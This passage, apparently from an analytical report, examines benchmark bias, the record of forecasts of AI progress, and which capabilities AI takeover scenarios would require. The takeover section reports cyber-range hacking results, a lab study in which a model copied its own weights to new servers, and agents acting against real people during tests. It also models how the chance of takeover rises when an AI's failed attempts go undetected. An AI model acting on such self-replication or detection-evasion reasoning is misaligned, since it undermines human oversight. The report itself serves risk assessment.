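| ARC-AGI-1 | −1.02 | 0.47 | 1.57 |
| Jaggedness index, two tests | 1.50 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Invented weak spot | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
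| Jaggedness index, three tests | 1.70 | 1.76 | 1.94 |

On the two real tests, the model gets smoother with each improvement. With the third task included, the same improvements make it more jagged, because they widen the gap between its performance on those tests and its unchanged performance on the third. Both calculations are correct, but the first omits the task that reverses the trend, and researchers leave out tasks like this because nobody can score them.

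The index also depends on the comparison group. The maths baseline comes from AIME contestants, who are far better at mathematics than most people. With ordinary adults as the baseline, the AIME values would probably reach the limit of 3, raising the index for the two real tests to 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro. Morris and colleagues present the two-test case only as an illustration and don't endorse those tests as a measure of jaggedness.

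### Less biased samples

Researchers could reduce the bias by listing weak spots before deciding which ones to test. The list should include those that have no test, marked as unmeasured, so that the share of weak spots counted as closed isn't based only on those that are easy to score. Making the list in advance would also prevent researchers from adding a weakness only after a new model had fixed it.

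Morris and colleagues discuss three possible starting points. Psychologists' classifications of mental abilities have a manageable ten to twenty broad categories, but they may miss abilities that matter for AI and not for people. Occupational databases are closer to real work, but they are hard to cover fully and may become outdated as AI changes jobs. The American O*NET lists 232 work activities, and the European ESCO lists about 14,000 skills. Records of how people use AI show actual demand, but they have a selection problem because people stop giving AI the tasks it does badly.

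Sampling from an occupational database seems the most promising of these. Researchers could draw tasks at random, weight them by how much time people spend on them, and pay experts to grade the results when no program can. They would then track the tasks that models failed. To avoid the problem with Apex, they should take the starting score from a second run, since some of the first failures will have been bad luck. A random sample of 50 weak spots would be enough to distinguish a true closure rate of 31 per cent from one of 66, because the standard error at 31 per cent would be about 6.5 percentage points.

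Finally, researchers should report closure rates separately for tasks that are easy and hard to check. In the invented example, those rates would be about 80 and 10 per cent. Applying them to the 3 easy-to-check and 63 hard-to-check weak spots without benchmarks would give the correct closure rate of 13 per cent. In practice, the rate for hard-to-check tasks would be very uncertain. If one of the seven hard-to-check weak spots with benchmarks closed, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from under 1 per cent to 58 per cent. More tests of hard-to-check work would therefore improve the estimate much more than another mathematics benchmark.

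The 13 weak spots compared earlier give a rough idea of what such a report would look like. Seven are easy to check, at least in their main form, and four of those have closed, each on at least one test. None of the other six has closed. This fits the selection argument but doesn't test it independently, because the list includes some weaknesses chosen because they had closed and others chosen because they had lasted.

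Researchers would also need to judge how checkable each task is before they know whether AI has overcome it. Mathematical proofs, for example, would have been classed as hard to check in early 2025. They became much easier to check over the next year, so anyone classifying them today would probably count them as a checkable weakness that closed.

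## What forecasters expected, and how to estimate the next closure

In 2021 and 2022, forecasters mostly expected AI's weakness in competition mathematics to last years longer than it did. Their forecasts improved once reasoning models existed, but they still made large errors, sometimes by expecting progress sooner than it came.

### Forecasts of MATH scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had produced the MATH problems, commissioned professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score on MATH as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The record at the time was 6.9 per cent. As Steinhardt (2022) recounts in *AI forecasting one year in*, the forecasters predicted 12.7 per cent for June 2022. The actual best score was 50.3 per cent, which Minerva reached by majority vote.

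Google published that result on the day the question closed. Had it published a day later, the forecast would have looked good, but only for a while, because the forecasters hadn't expected a score above 50 per cent until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that was too optimistic. He also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which put 50.3 per cent at around the 75th percentile for 2026.

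Progress was slower than forecast on one of the contest's other tests, which measured how well image classifiers withstand deliberately altered pictures. So the forecasters didn't underestimate AI progress in every area.

Steinhardt then made his own forecast for June 2023 by listing possible sources of improvement and estimating how much each might add. The actual result, 69.6 per cent, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he judged that he had identified most of the right sources but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data.

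### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts in the subjects covered and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting competitions. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

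Superforecasters and experts predicted the year in which an AI would win a gold medal at the IMO. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent probability to gold by July 2025, which is what happened, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Superforecasters gave a 9.3 per cent probability to the score that models reached on MATH, and experts gave it 21.4 per cent. Both groups also underestimated progress on two tests of language and general knowledge.

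In climate technology, forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, so the experts' better results on AI don't show that they were better forecasters in general.

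Some of the superforecasters may have missed the news of Minerva's result. In the first round, around July 2022, they put the 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score at 55 per cent, less than five points above what Minerva had just achieved. Steinhardt points out that the experts may have done better partly because they knew about Minerva.

### The bet on Olympiad gold

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, researchers who had long disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance, made predictions about AI at the IMO. Christiano restated them the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI system built before the contest would win gold within its time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 per cent chance to a slightly different event, "the technical capability existing by end of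 2025".

Yudkowsky and Christiano measured the stakes in bits of "epistemic credit". If two people give an event probabilities of 16 and 8 per cent and it happens, the evidence favours the first by two to one, which is one bit. If it doesn't happen, the evidence favours the second by only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to one. The event they were forecasting happened in July 2025, so Yudkowsky gained one bit. Christiano had cautioned that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so observers might reasonably change their views by less.

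Christiano's explanation of his error, on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, is more useful than the score. He first guessed that a gold in 2025 was completely out of reach. He raised his estimate within a week, before any new AI result, because he looked at past problems and medal thresholds. He thinks people tend to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field. He also expected any gold to go to a conventional theorem prover in a year with a low threshold, and thought language models were very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems.

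Both winning models missed the sixth problem. Christiano had put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem by 2025 at 4 per cent, and none did until 2026. Epoch AI argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, so if one of the five had been harder, the same models might have fallen short of gold and Christiano would have won.

Even people close to the work were surprised. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei of OpenAI's winning team recalled thinking a gold in 2025 was "really unlikely" when a colleague asked him about it in his first week at the company.

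### After the first reasoning models

In December 2024, Chollet expected that o3 might score below 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and it scored well below that. But his forecast covered only one model and gave no date for when the gap would close. Anyone who took it to mean that the new puzzles would stay hard for AI for years was proved wrong within 16 months.

Around the same time, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025 in a survey. Most of those with experience in AI had worked in it for five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath, 40 per cent, was almost exactly right. They had a great advantage over the forecasters of 2022, because they could already see from o3's reported score of about 25 per cent that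 the new training method worked on such problems.

Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Some had reasoned that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores begin to climb steeply, which is often true, but scores on this one levelled off earlier than they expected. Their forecasts for Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity problems, were 20 points too low. Some had assumed that companies would avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking.

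Other forecasts moved later. In early 2025 the median date on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was 7 April 2026. By November, according to a list on the page for qumeric's question *AI wins IOI gold medal* (2022), it was 28 August 2026, even though two closed models had won gold by then. The IMO takes place once a year, so after the 2025 contest passed without an open-source gold, some of the probability had to move to later contests. The delay of almost five months therefore isn't necessarily evidence that forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI.

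The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, company staff, policy experts and superforecasters. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed. The miss is less dramatic than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that the previous four leaders had each solved one problem, and only three different problems in total.

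In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on the panel, surveyed in April and May, expected the longest time horizon at 80 per cent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR estimated that a preview of Claude Mythos had reached 3.1 hours.

The panel also predicted when that horizon would reach 8 hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Going from 3.1 to 8 hours takes about 1.4 doublings. At six months per doubling, the slow end of the range METR found for programming and similar work, that is a little over eight months, so a simple trend line points to early 2027. The panelists may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, but an 8-hour horizon would also be hard to measure. At the usual ratio, an 80 per cent horizon of 8 hours implies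 a 50 per cent horizon of about 40 hours, far beyond the reliable range of METR's current tasks.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happens. The definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Those tasks include much work that no program can check, so someone could expect AI to score highly on benchmarks soon and still give a date as late as 2050.

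Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show a similar split between mathematics and logistics. In January 2026 she chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80 per cent chance of managing by the end of the year, and five that she put at about 20 per cent. By August, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts. AI had solved the hardest IMO problem and produced new results that she thought met the spirit of her harder task, a publishable research paper. Logistics was only roughly on track. It was unclear whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party, which she had put at 80 per cent, and organising a wedding was still far off. She notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

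| Forecast made | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug–Sept 2021 | Best MATH score on 30 June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Nov 2021 | AI wins IMO gold, 2022–2025 | Christiano 8%; Yudkowsky at least 16% | yes, July 2025 |
| Nov 2021 | AI solves the hardest IMO problem, 2022–2025 | Christiano 4% | no |
| June–Oct 2022 | Year AI wins IMO gold: by 2025 | superforecasters 2.3%; experts 8.6% | yes, July 2025 |
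| June–Oct 2022 | MATH score: chance given to the actual result | superforecasters 9.3%; experts 21.4% | – |
| Dec 2024 | o3's score on ARC-AGI-2 | possibly under 30% | about 3% |
| Around Dec 2024 | Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Around Dec 2024 | Best SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Around Dec 2024 | Best OSWorld score, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
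| Around Dec 2024 | Best Cybench score, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Nov–Dec 2025 | Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | experts 14% | at least 33% |
| April–May 2026 | Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | experts 3.4 hours; superforecasters 3.5 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

### Simple rules

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both rules.

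But a rule can do well on average and miss every closure. Suppose, to invent an example, that one of 20 weak spots closes in a given year. A common way to score forecasts is to average the squared difference between each probability and what happened (1 if the weak spot closed, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The no-change rule gives every weak spot a zero chance and scores 1/20, or 0.05. A forecaster who gives 60 per cent to the one that closes and 25 per cent to each of the others scores

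(0.4² + 19 × 0.25²)/20 = 0.067

This forecaster identified the right weak spot but still did worse, because the false alarms on the other 19 outweighed the correct call.

The trend rule also fails when a new method arrives, as happened with ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024. Trend lines became much more useful after reasoning models appeared, as with METR's time horizons. A trend line is therefore a good starting point for a weakness that is already shrinking steadily. If a weakness has barely shrunk, a forecaster can start from how often such weaknesses close and raise the estimate only if specific evidence justifies it.

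### Estimating one closure

Wedding planning is a suitable test case because no standard benchmark covers it. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The forecaster first needs a threshold and a date. For example, the question could be whether, by 31 December 2028, professional planners judging blind will accept a commercial AI agent's plans for staged 100-guest weddings as often as a human planner's. Actors would play the couple and the suppliers. The question should also fix the budget, the tools and the number of attempts, since these can change the answer. Soon after the record on the MATH benchmark reached 69.6 per cent in 2023, GPT-4 scored 84.3 per cent by running code, which the rules of the forecasting question about MATH didn't allow. Christiano said he would have raised his forecast from 8 to 10 per cent if AI companies had had until the end of 2025 to attempt that year's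 problems. His experience is also a good reason to look at examples of the task before choosing a number.

The forecaster then needs a base rate, the share of comparable weak spots that closed within a similar period. Comparable weak spots should be about as hard to check, because past benchmarks overstate how often hard-to-check weaknesses close. A forecaster might put the rate for tasks like wedding planning at 10 per cent in two years, for example. The rate for easily checked tasks would be higher, and past benchmarks are a reasonable guide to it. A reader of Steinhardt's first review mentioned LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year. A forecaster who knew of that case in 2021 might have thought a similar jump on MATH more likely.

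The third step is to check whether the model sometimes succeeds, because training can reinforce occasional successes. Researchers could run the best agent 20 times on each staged wedding and have the judges review every plan. If the judges accept at least one plan for most of the weddings, how much this should raise the estimate depends on how often the same sign appeared in past cases that closed and in those that didn't.

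Imagine 100 past weak spots that were equally hard to check, of which 10 closed within two years. Eight of those 10 had shown occasional success beforehand, and so had 18 of the 90 that stayed open. The sign was therefore four times as common among weak spots that closed (80 per cent compared with 20). Of the 26 that showed it, 8 closed, or 31 per cent. In terms of odds,

odds after = odds before × K = (1/9) × 4 = 4/9

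where K is how many times likelier the evidence is if closure is near. Odds of 4 to 9 are a probability of 4/13, again 31 per cent.

If 36 of the 90 had shown occasional success, K would be 2 and the estimate only 18 per cent. If the sign were equally common in both groups, the estimate would stay at 10 per cent. With the original numbers, the estimate would fall to about 3 per cent if the judges rejected nearly every plan, since only 2 of the 74 weak spots without the sign closed.

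| Base rate | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 17% | 30% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 31% | 47% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% |

The forecaster should also look for a new checker or harness. A company might build a simulated town in which programs play guests and caterers, and then check the bookings, budget and dietary requirements automatically. If such a checker were three times as likely to appear when closure is near as when it is not, and independent of the first sign, K would rise to 12 and the estimate to 57 per cent. But the agent may have started to succeed because its developer trained it in that town, in which case the two signs are mostly the same evidence. If the second sign multiplies the odds by only 1.25, the estimate is 36 per cent. The forecaster can test a new harness, such as one that keeps notes over months of planning, more directly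 by running the same weddings again with it.

The last step is to state a range. Without the simulated town, a base rate between 5 and 20 per cent and a K between 2 and 4 give a range of 10 to 50 per cent, with a central estimate of 31 per cent. The range is wide mostly because no one knows much about closure rates for work that is hard to check.

Estimates for different weak spots also shouldn't be treated as independent. If ten weak spots each have a 31 per cent chance of closing, about three should close on average, but a single new training method could close most of them, and without it, all ten could stay open.

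## Capabilities that takeover scenarios require

An AI system would need more than the ability to solve Olympiad problems and ARC puzzles to seize control. Takeover scenarios assume other abilities, some of which look much more like mathematics than others.

Bengio and colleagues list capabilities that could let an AI system undermine human control, including persuasion, deception, self-replication, awareness of its own situation and the ability to act autonomously over long periods. They add that offensive cyber skills could help a system resist shutdown, and that experts disagree about which combination of abilities a takeover would require. Morris and colleagues point to AI research, since a system that excelled at it might improve itself. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, also relies on this kind of self-improvement.

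Bengio and colleagues' list of capabilities does not include acting in the physical world. An AI system might not need this ability if people kept working. Otherwise, it would have to run power stations, data centres and chip factories itself.

### Breaking into computer systems

Hacking is easy to check, because a program can confirm whether an agent has obtained a particular password or file. The most detailed public results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its simulation The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. According to AISI's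 *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs a month later and solved a second simulation in 3 of 10.

Completion rates make this progress look more abrupt than it was. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, accuracy per step would only have to rise from 96.3 to 98.4 per cent for completions to go from 3 to 6 in 10. On the same assumption, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22 per cent of its runs and have only an 8 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row, as Opus 4.6 did. So a few steps were probably much harder than the rest, though ten runs are too few to be sure.

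AISI also estimates time horizons from a larger set of short, self-contained cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months, which would be an 8-fold increase over two years. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, which would be a 34-fold increase over two years. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, but AISI couldn't tell whether a new trend had begun. Only six of its tasks take people eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on computation.

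AISI then built a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route to the goal (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a success rate of at least 78 per cent under those conditions. The test took five months to design and build, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)).

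Those conditions helped the models considerably. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main caveats: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's protections, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

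A separate test on real software and hardware shows a large but less complete improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

Agents have also shown some of this ability outside benchmarks. In several incidents in 2026, agents being tested acted against real people or outside systems in ways their operators had not intended, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

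AI's ability to hack unmonitored networks has improved much as its ability in mathematics did. There are no comparable scores for hacking against a security team that notices an intrusion and responds, and AI has improved slowly at tasks with an active opponent.

### AI research

Some AI research is as easy to check as a programming contest. If the goal is to train a small language model faster, a program can time the training run. Agents have already beaten human experts at tasks like this. Choosing a good question, or recognising that an approach has failed, is much harder to score.

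Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested these harder parts in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

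The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions close to the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, nearly all the same problems appeared.

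Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers, who knew that an AI had written them, may have preferred their own approach. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since. Still, the agents' mistakes were too basic to be explained by biased reviewing. They resemble the failures to monitor one's own work that Mineault and colleagues found in the chess task.

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, had much better results in theoretical work. They gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field, but no scientific ideas, and told them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they estimated that a full review would take months, so they don't know how much of the work is correct or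 new. Some of the agents used newer models than those Kirgis and colleagues tested, but the subject probably mattered too, because software can check some proofs and there is no comparable check for the design of an experiment.

AI companies' own measures are harder to assess. OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues note that the model's 81-page safety document doesn't mention this. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

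Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, which is compatible with such a fast rise in Claude's share. Suppose AI takes over a share s of the work and does it instantly, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

For s = 0.26, this is 1.35. To double the pace, AI would have to take over half the work and do it instantly. METR estimated in November that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. For that to be right, AI would have to have taken over much more of the work by then, or greatly sped up the part that people still led.

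### Persuasion

Persuasion is harder to test than hacking because the tests need human participants. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from AISI and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are a better measure of persuasion than survey answers, which cost the respondent nothing.

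AI's skill at persuasion counts against the view that AI will be strong only where a program can check the results. One possible explanation is that ordinary training rewards persuasion by accident. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at getting the answers right. Companies that train models on users' approval may be doing something similar on a much larger scale.

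Takeover scenarios usually require an AI to do more than win over one person in one conversation. Toner thinks AI is already very good at building relationships with individuals by text, but expects it will be a long time before it can handle a video call full of people with conflicting interests as well as an experienced executive can. Trust earned over years is also difficult to simulate in training. So AI was hardly weak at persuasion in single conversations to begin with, but persuading groups and building trust over time have the features of weaknesses that lasted.

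### Self-replication

In a simulation, a program can easily check whether a model has copied itself to another machine and started running there, but the results Bengio and colleagues report are old. AISI's 2025 tests covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power and unevenly on the others. In a separate laboratory study, researchers presented files to a model as its own code and parameters, and the model copied them to new servers when given the opportunity.

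Outside the laboratory, the models of early 2026 couldn't reliably complete some of the necessary steps, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks. Bengio and colleagues considered the gap between the demonstrations and robust survival large. The gap has probably shrunk since then, given how much better models have become at hacking and programming, but Bengio and colleagues give no newer scores to show by how much. The remaining obstacles depend on companies, which can change their checks when someone gets past them, so a high score in a fixed simulation could overstate a model's chances.

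### Long projects without fatal errors

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet work alone for as long as a takeover would require, because agents still failed at longer tasks.

By the end of the year, this no longer held for every long task. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security, and the models tested hypotheses and repaired their own tools. Gusev and Bernal Neira also describe a project in which about ten thousand OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The agents produced a proof that one version of the equations can break down, and a computer check in Lean took another 17 hours. Mathematicians had not finished reviewing the proof when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote.

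Both projects had a definite goal and software that could check the result. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had no such check, and they stopped early with inadequate papers even though they had six days. An agent's ability to keep working for days therefore seems to depend heavily on whether it can tell how well it is doing.

Takeover differs from both kinds of project because a failed attempt can alert people. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure gets the system caught and stopped with probability d. If it keeps trying until it succeeds or is stopped, its chance of eventual success is

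P = p / (p + d(1 − p))

A system with a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt (p) is certain to succeed eventually if it keeps trying and is never caught. If each failure carries a 10 per cent chance of being caught (d), the system's overall chance of success (P) is 34 per cent. If d is 50 per cent, P is about 10 per cent. Benchmarks measure something like p, but they don't measure d, which depends on how closely people are watching. Poor reliability therefore hinders a system much less when its failures go unnoticed than when they are conspicuous.

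### Action in the physical world

Robotics is the clearest lasting gap, since robots still fail at most household tasks. AI agents wrote proofs for Gusev and Bernal Neira in five theoretical fields, but in a sixth field they could only propose untested laboratory experiments.

An AI system trying to gain influence could partly make up for its physical limitations by paying or persuading people to act for it, but it would still depend on people who might refuse or report it.

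The table sets the six capabilities side by side.

| Capability | Cheap to check? | Main result | Most similar to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into systems | yes | hardened network solved in every completed run | mathematics, except against active defenders |
| AI research | engineering yes, judgement no | all engineering done, both papers rejected | mathematics for engineering, lasting gaps for judgement |
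| Persuasion | partly | better than human experts in conversation | neither |
| Self-replication | yes, in simulation | good on some steps, uneven on others (2025) | mathematics in simulation, unclear outside |
| Long projects | only if the goal is | runs of over 40 hours on a checkable goal | gaps that are shrinking |
| Physical action | no | 12% of household tasks | lasting gaps |

### Will the remaining gaps close?

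Many people expect the remaining gaps to close because so many have closed already. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a measured failure is evidence about one model on one date, and that since 2019 later models have passed such limits within months. They accept that the trend could stop. Toner describes, without endorsing, a more ambitious argument that AI will fix its own weaknesses once it can do AI research. She cites a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner that extends a straight line from GPT-4 to an automated researcher. On this view, AI may not even need to fix every weakness, because a system can dominate without being good at every task.

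The argument that automated research would close AI's remaining gaps assumes that AI will acquire all research skills together, which is its weak point. So far, agents have mastered the engineering but shown poor judgement, and robotics research still requires slow physical experiments. The gaps that have closed were also mostly in tasks that are easy to check. If AI took over most of the research at a leading company and, several years later, still failed at a list of hard-to-check tasks drawn up in advance, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

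Morris and colleagues think AI's abilities will probably remain uneven. They regard this unevenness as a structural feature of current designs and training methods, and suggest that reinforcement learning on specific goals may increase it. They also argue that complex catastrophic acts usually require more than one skill, so a very uneven system would need people to do what it couldn't, and would arguably be less likely to escape control.

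As a rough calculation, if a plan needs six abilities and each works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the plan succeeds 53 per cent of the time. If one of them works only 10 per cent of the time, the plan's chance of success falls to 6 per cent. This assumes that the plan needs all six and that nobody else can supply the weak one. Morris and colleagues also warn that a system with great skill in one area but little common sense could cause accidents because its abilities are uneven.

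They concede that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacked. Success on unfamiliar, hard-to-check tasks without special training would be evidence of this. For example, the original authors might start accepting agents' papers in several fields, or models' scores on a fixed set of social and physical tasks might catch up with their scores in mathematics.

Toner is more concerned with the order in which AI's abilities arrive than with where AI ends up. She thinks those abilities may stay uneven, but she accepts that AI could eventually surpass people at most or all things, and her argument doesn't depend on which happens. The order affects who gains power and who can respond, which in turn affects how people develop AI next. She therefore wants researchers to push ahead with cyberdefence, biodefence and safety research now, so that these become some of AI's strengths.

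Abilities that improve at different rates can reach the same threshold years apart. A capability five doublings short of a threshold would reach it in about two years at AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, but would take more than eight years at the 20 months per doubling that METR found for self-driving. In cybersecurity, AISI treats the delay before freely downloadable models catch up with closed ones as time for defenders to prepare. Haigh puts that delay at four to six months.

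The order in which abilities arrive would matter much less if the important ones arrived almost together, or too quickly for anyone to use the time between them. Cybersecurity has already come close to this. No publicly released model had completed The Last Ones before April 2026, and a model released five months later solved Zero Energy, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. AISI raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, but progress still outpaced them.
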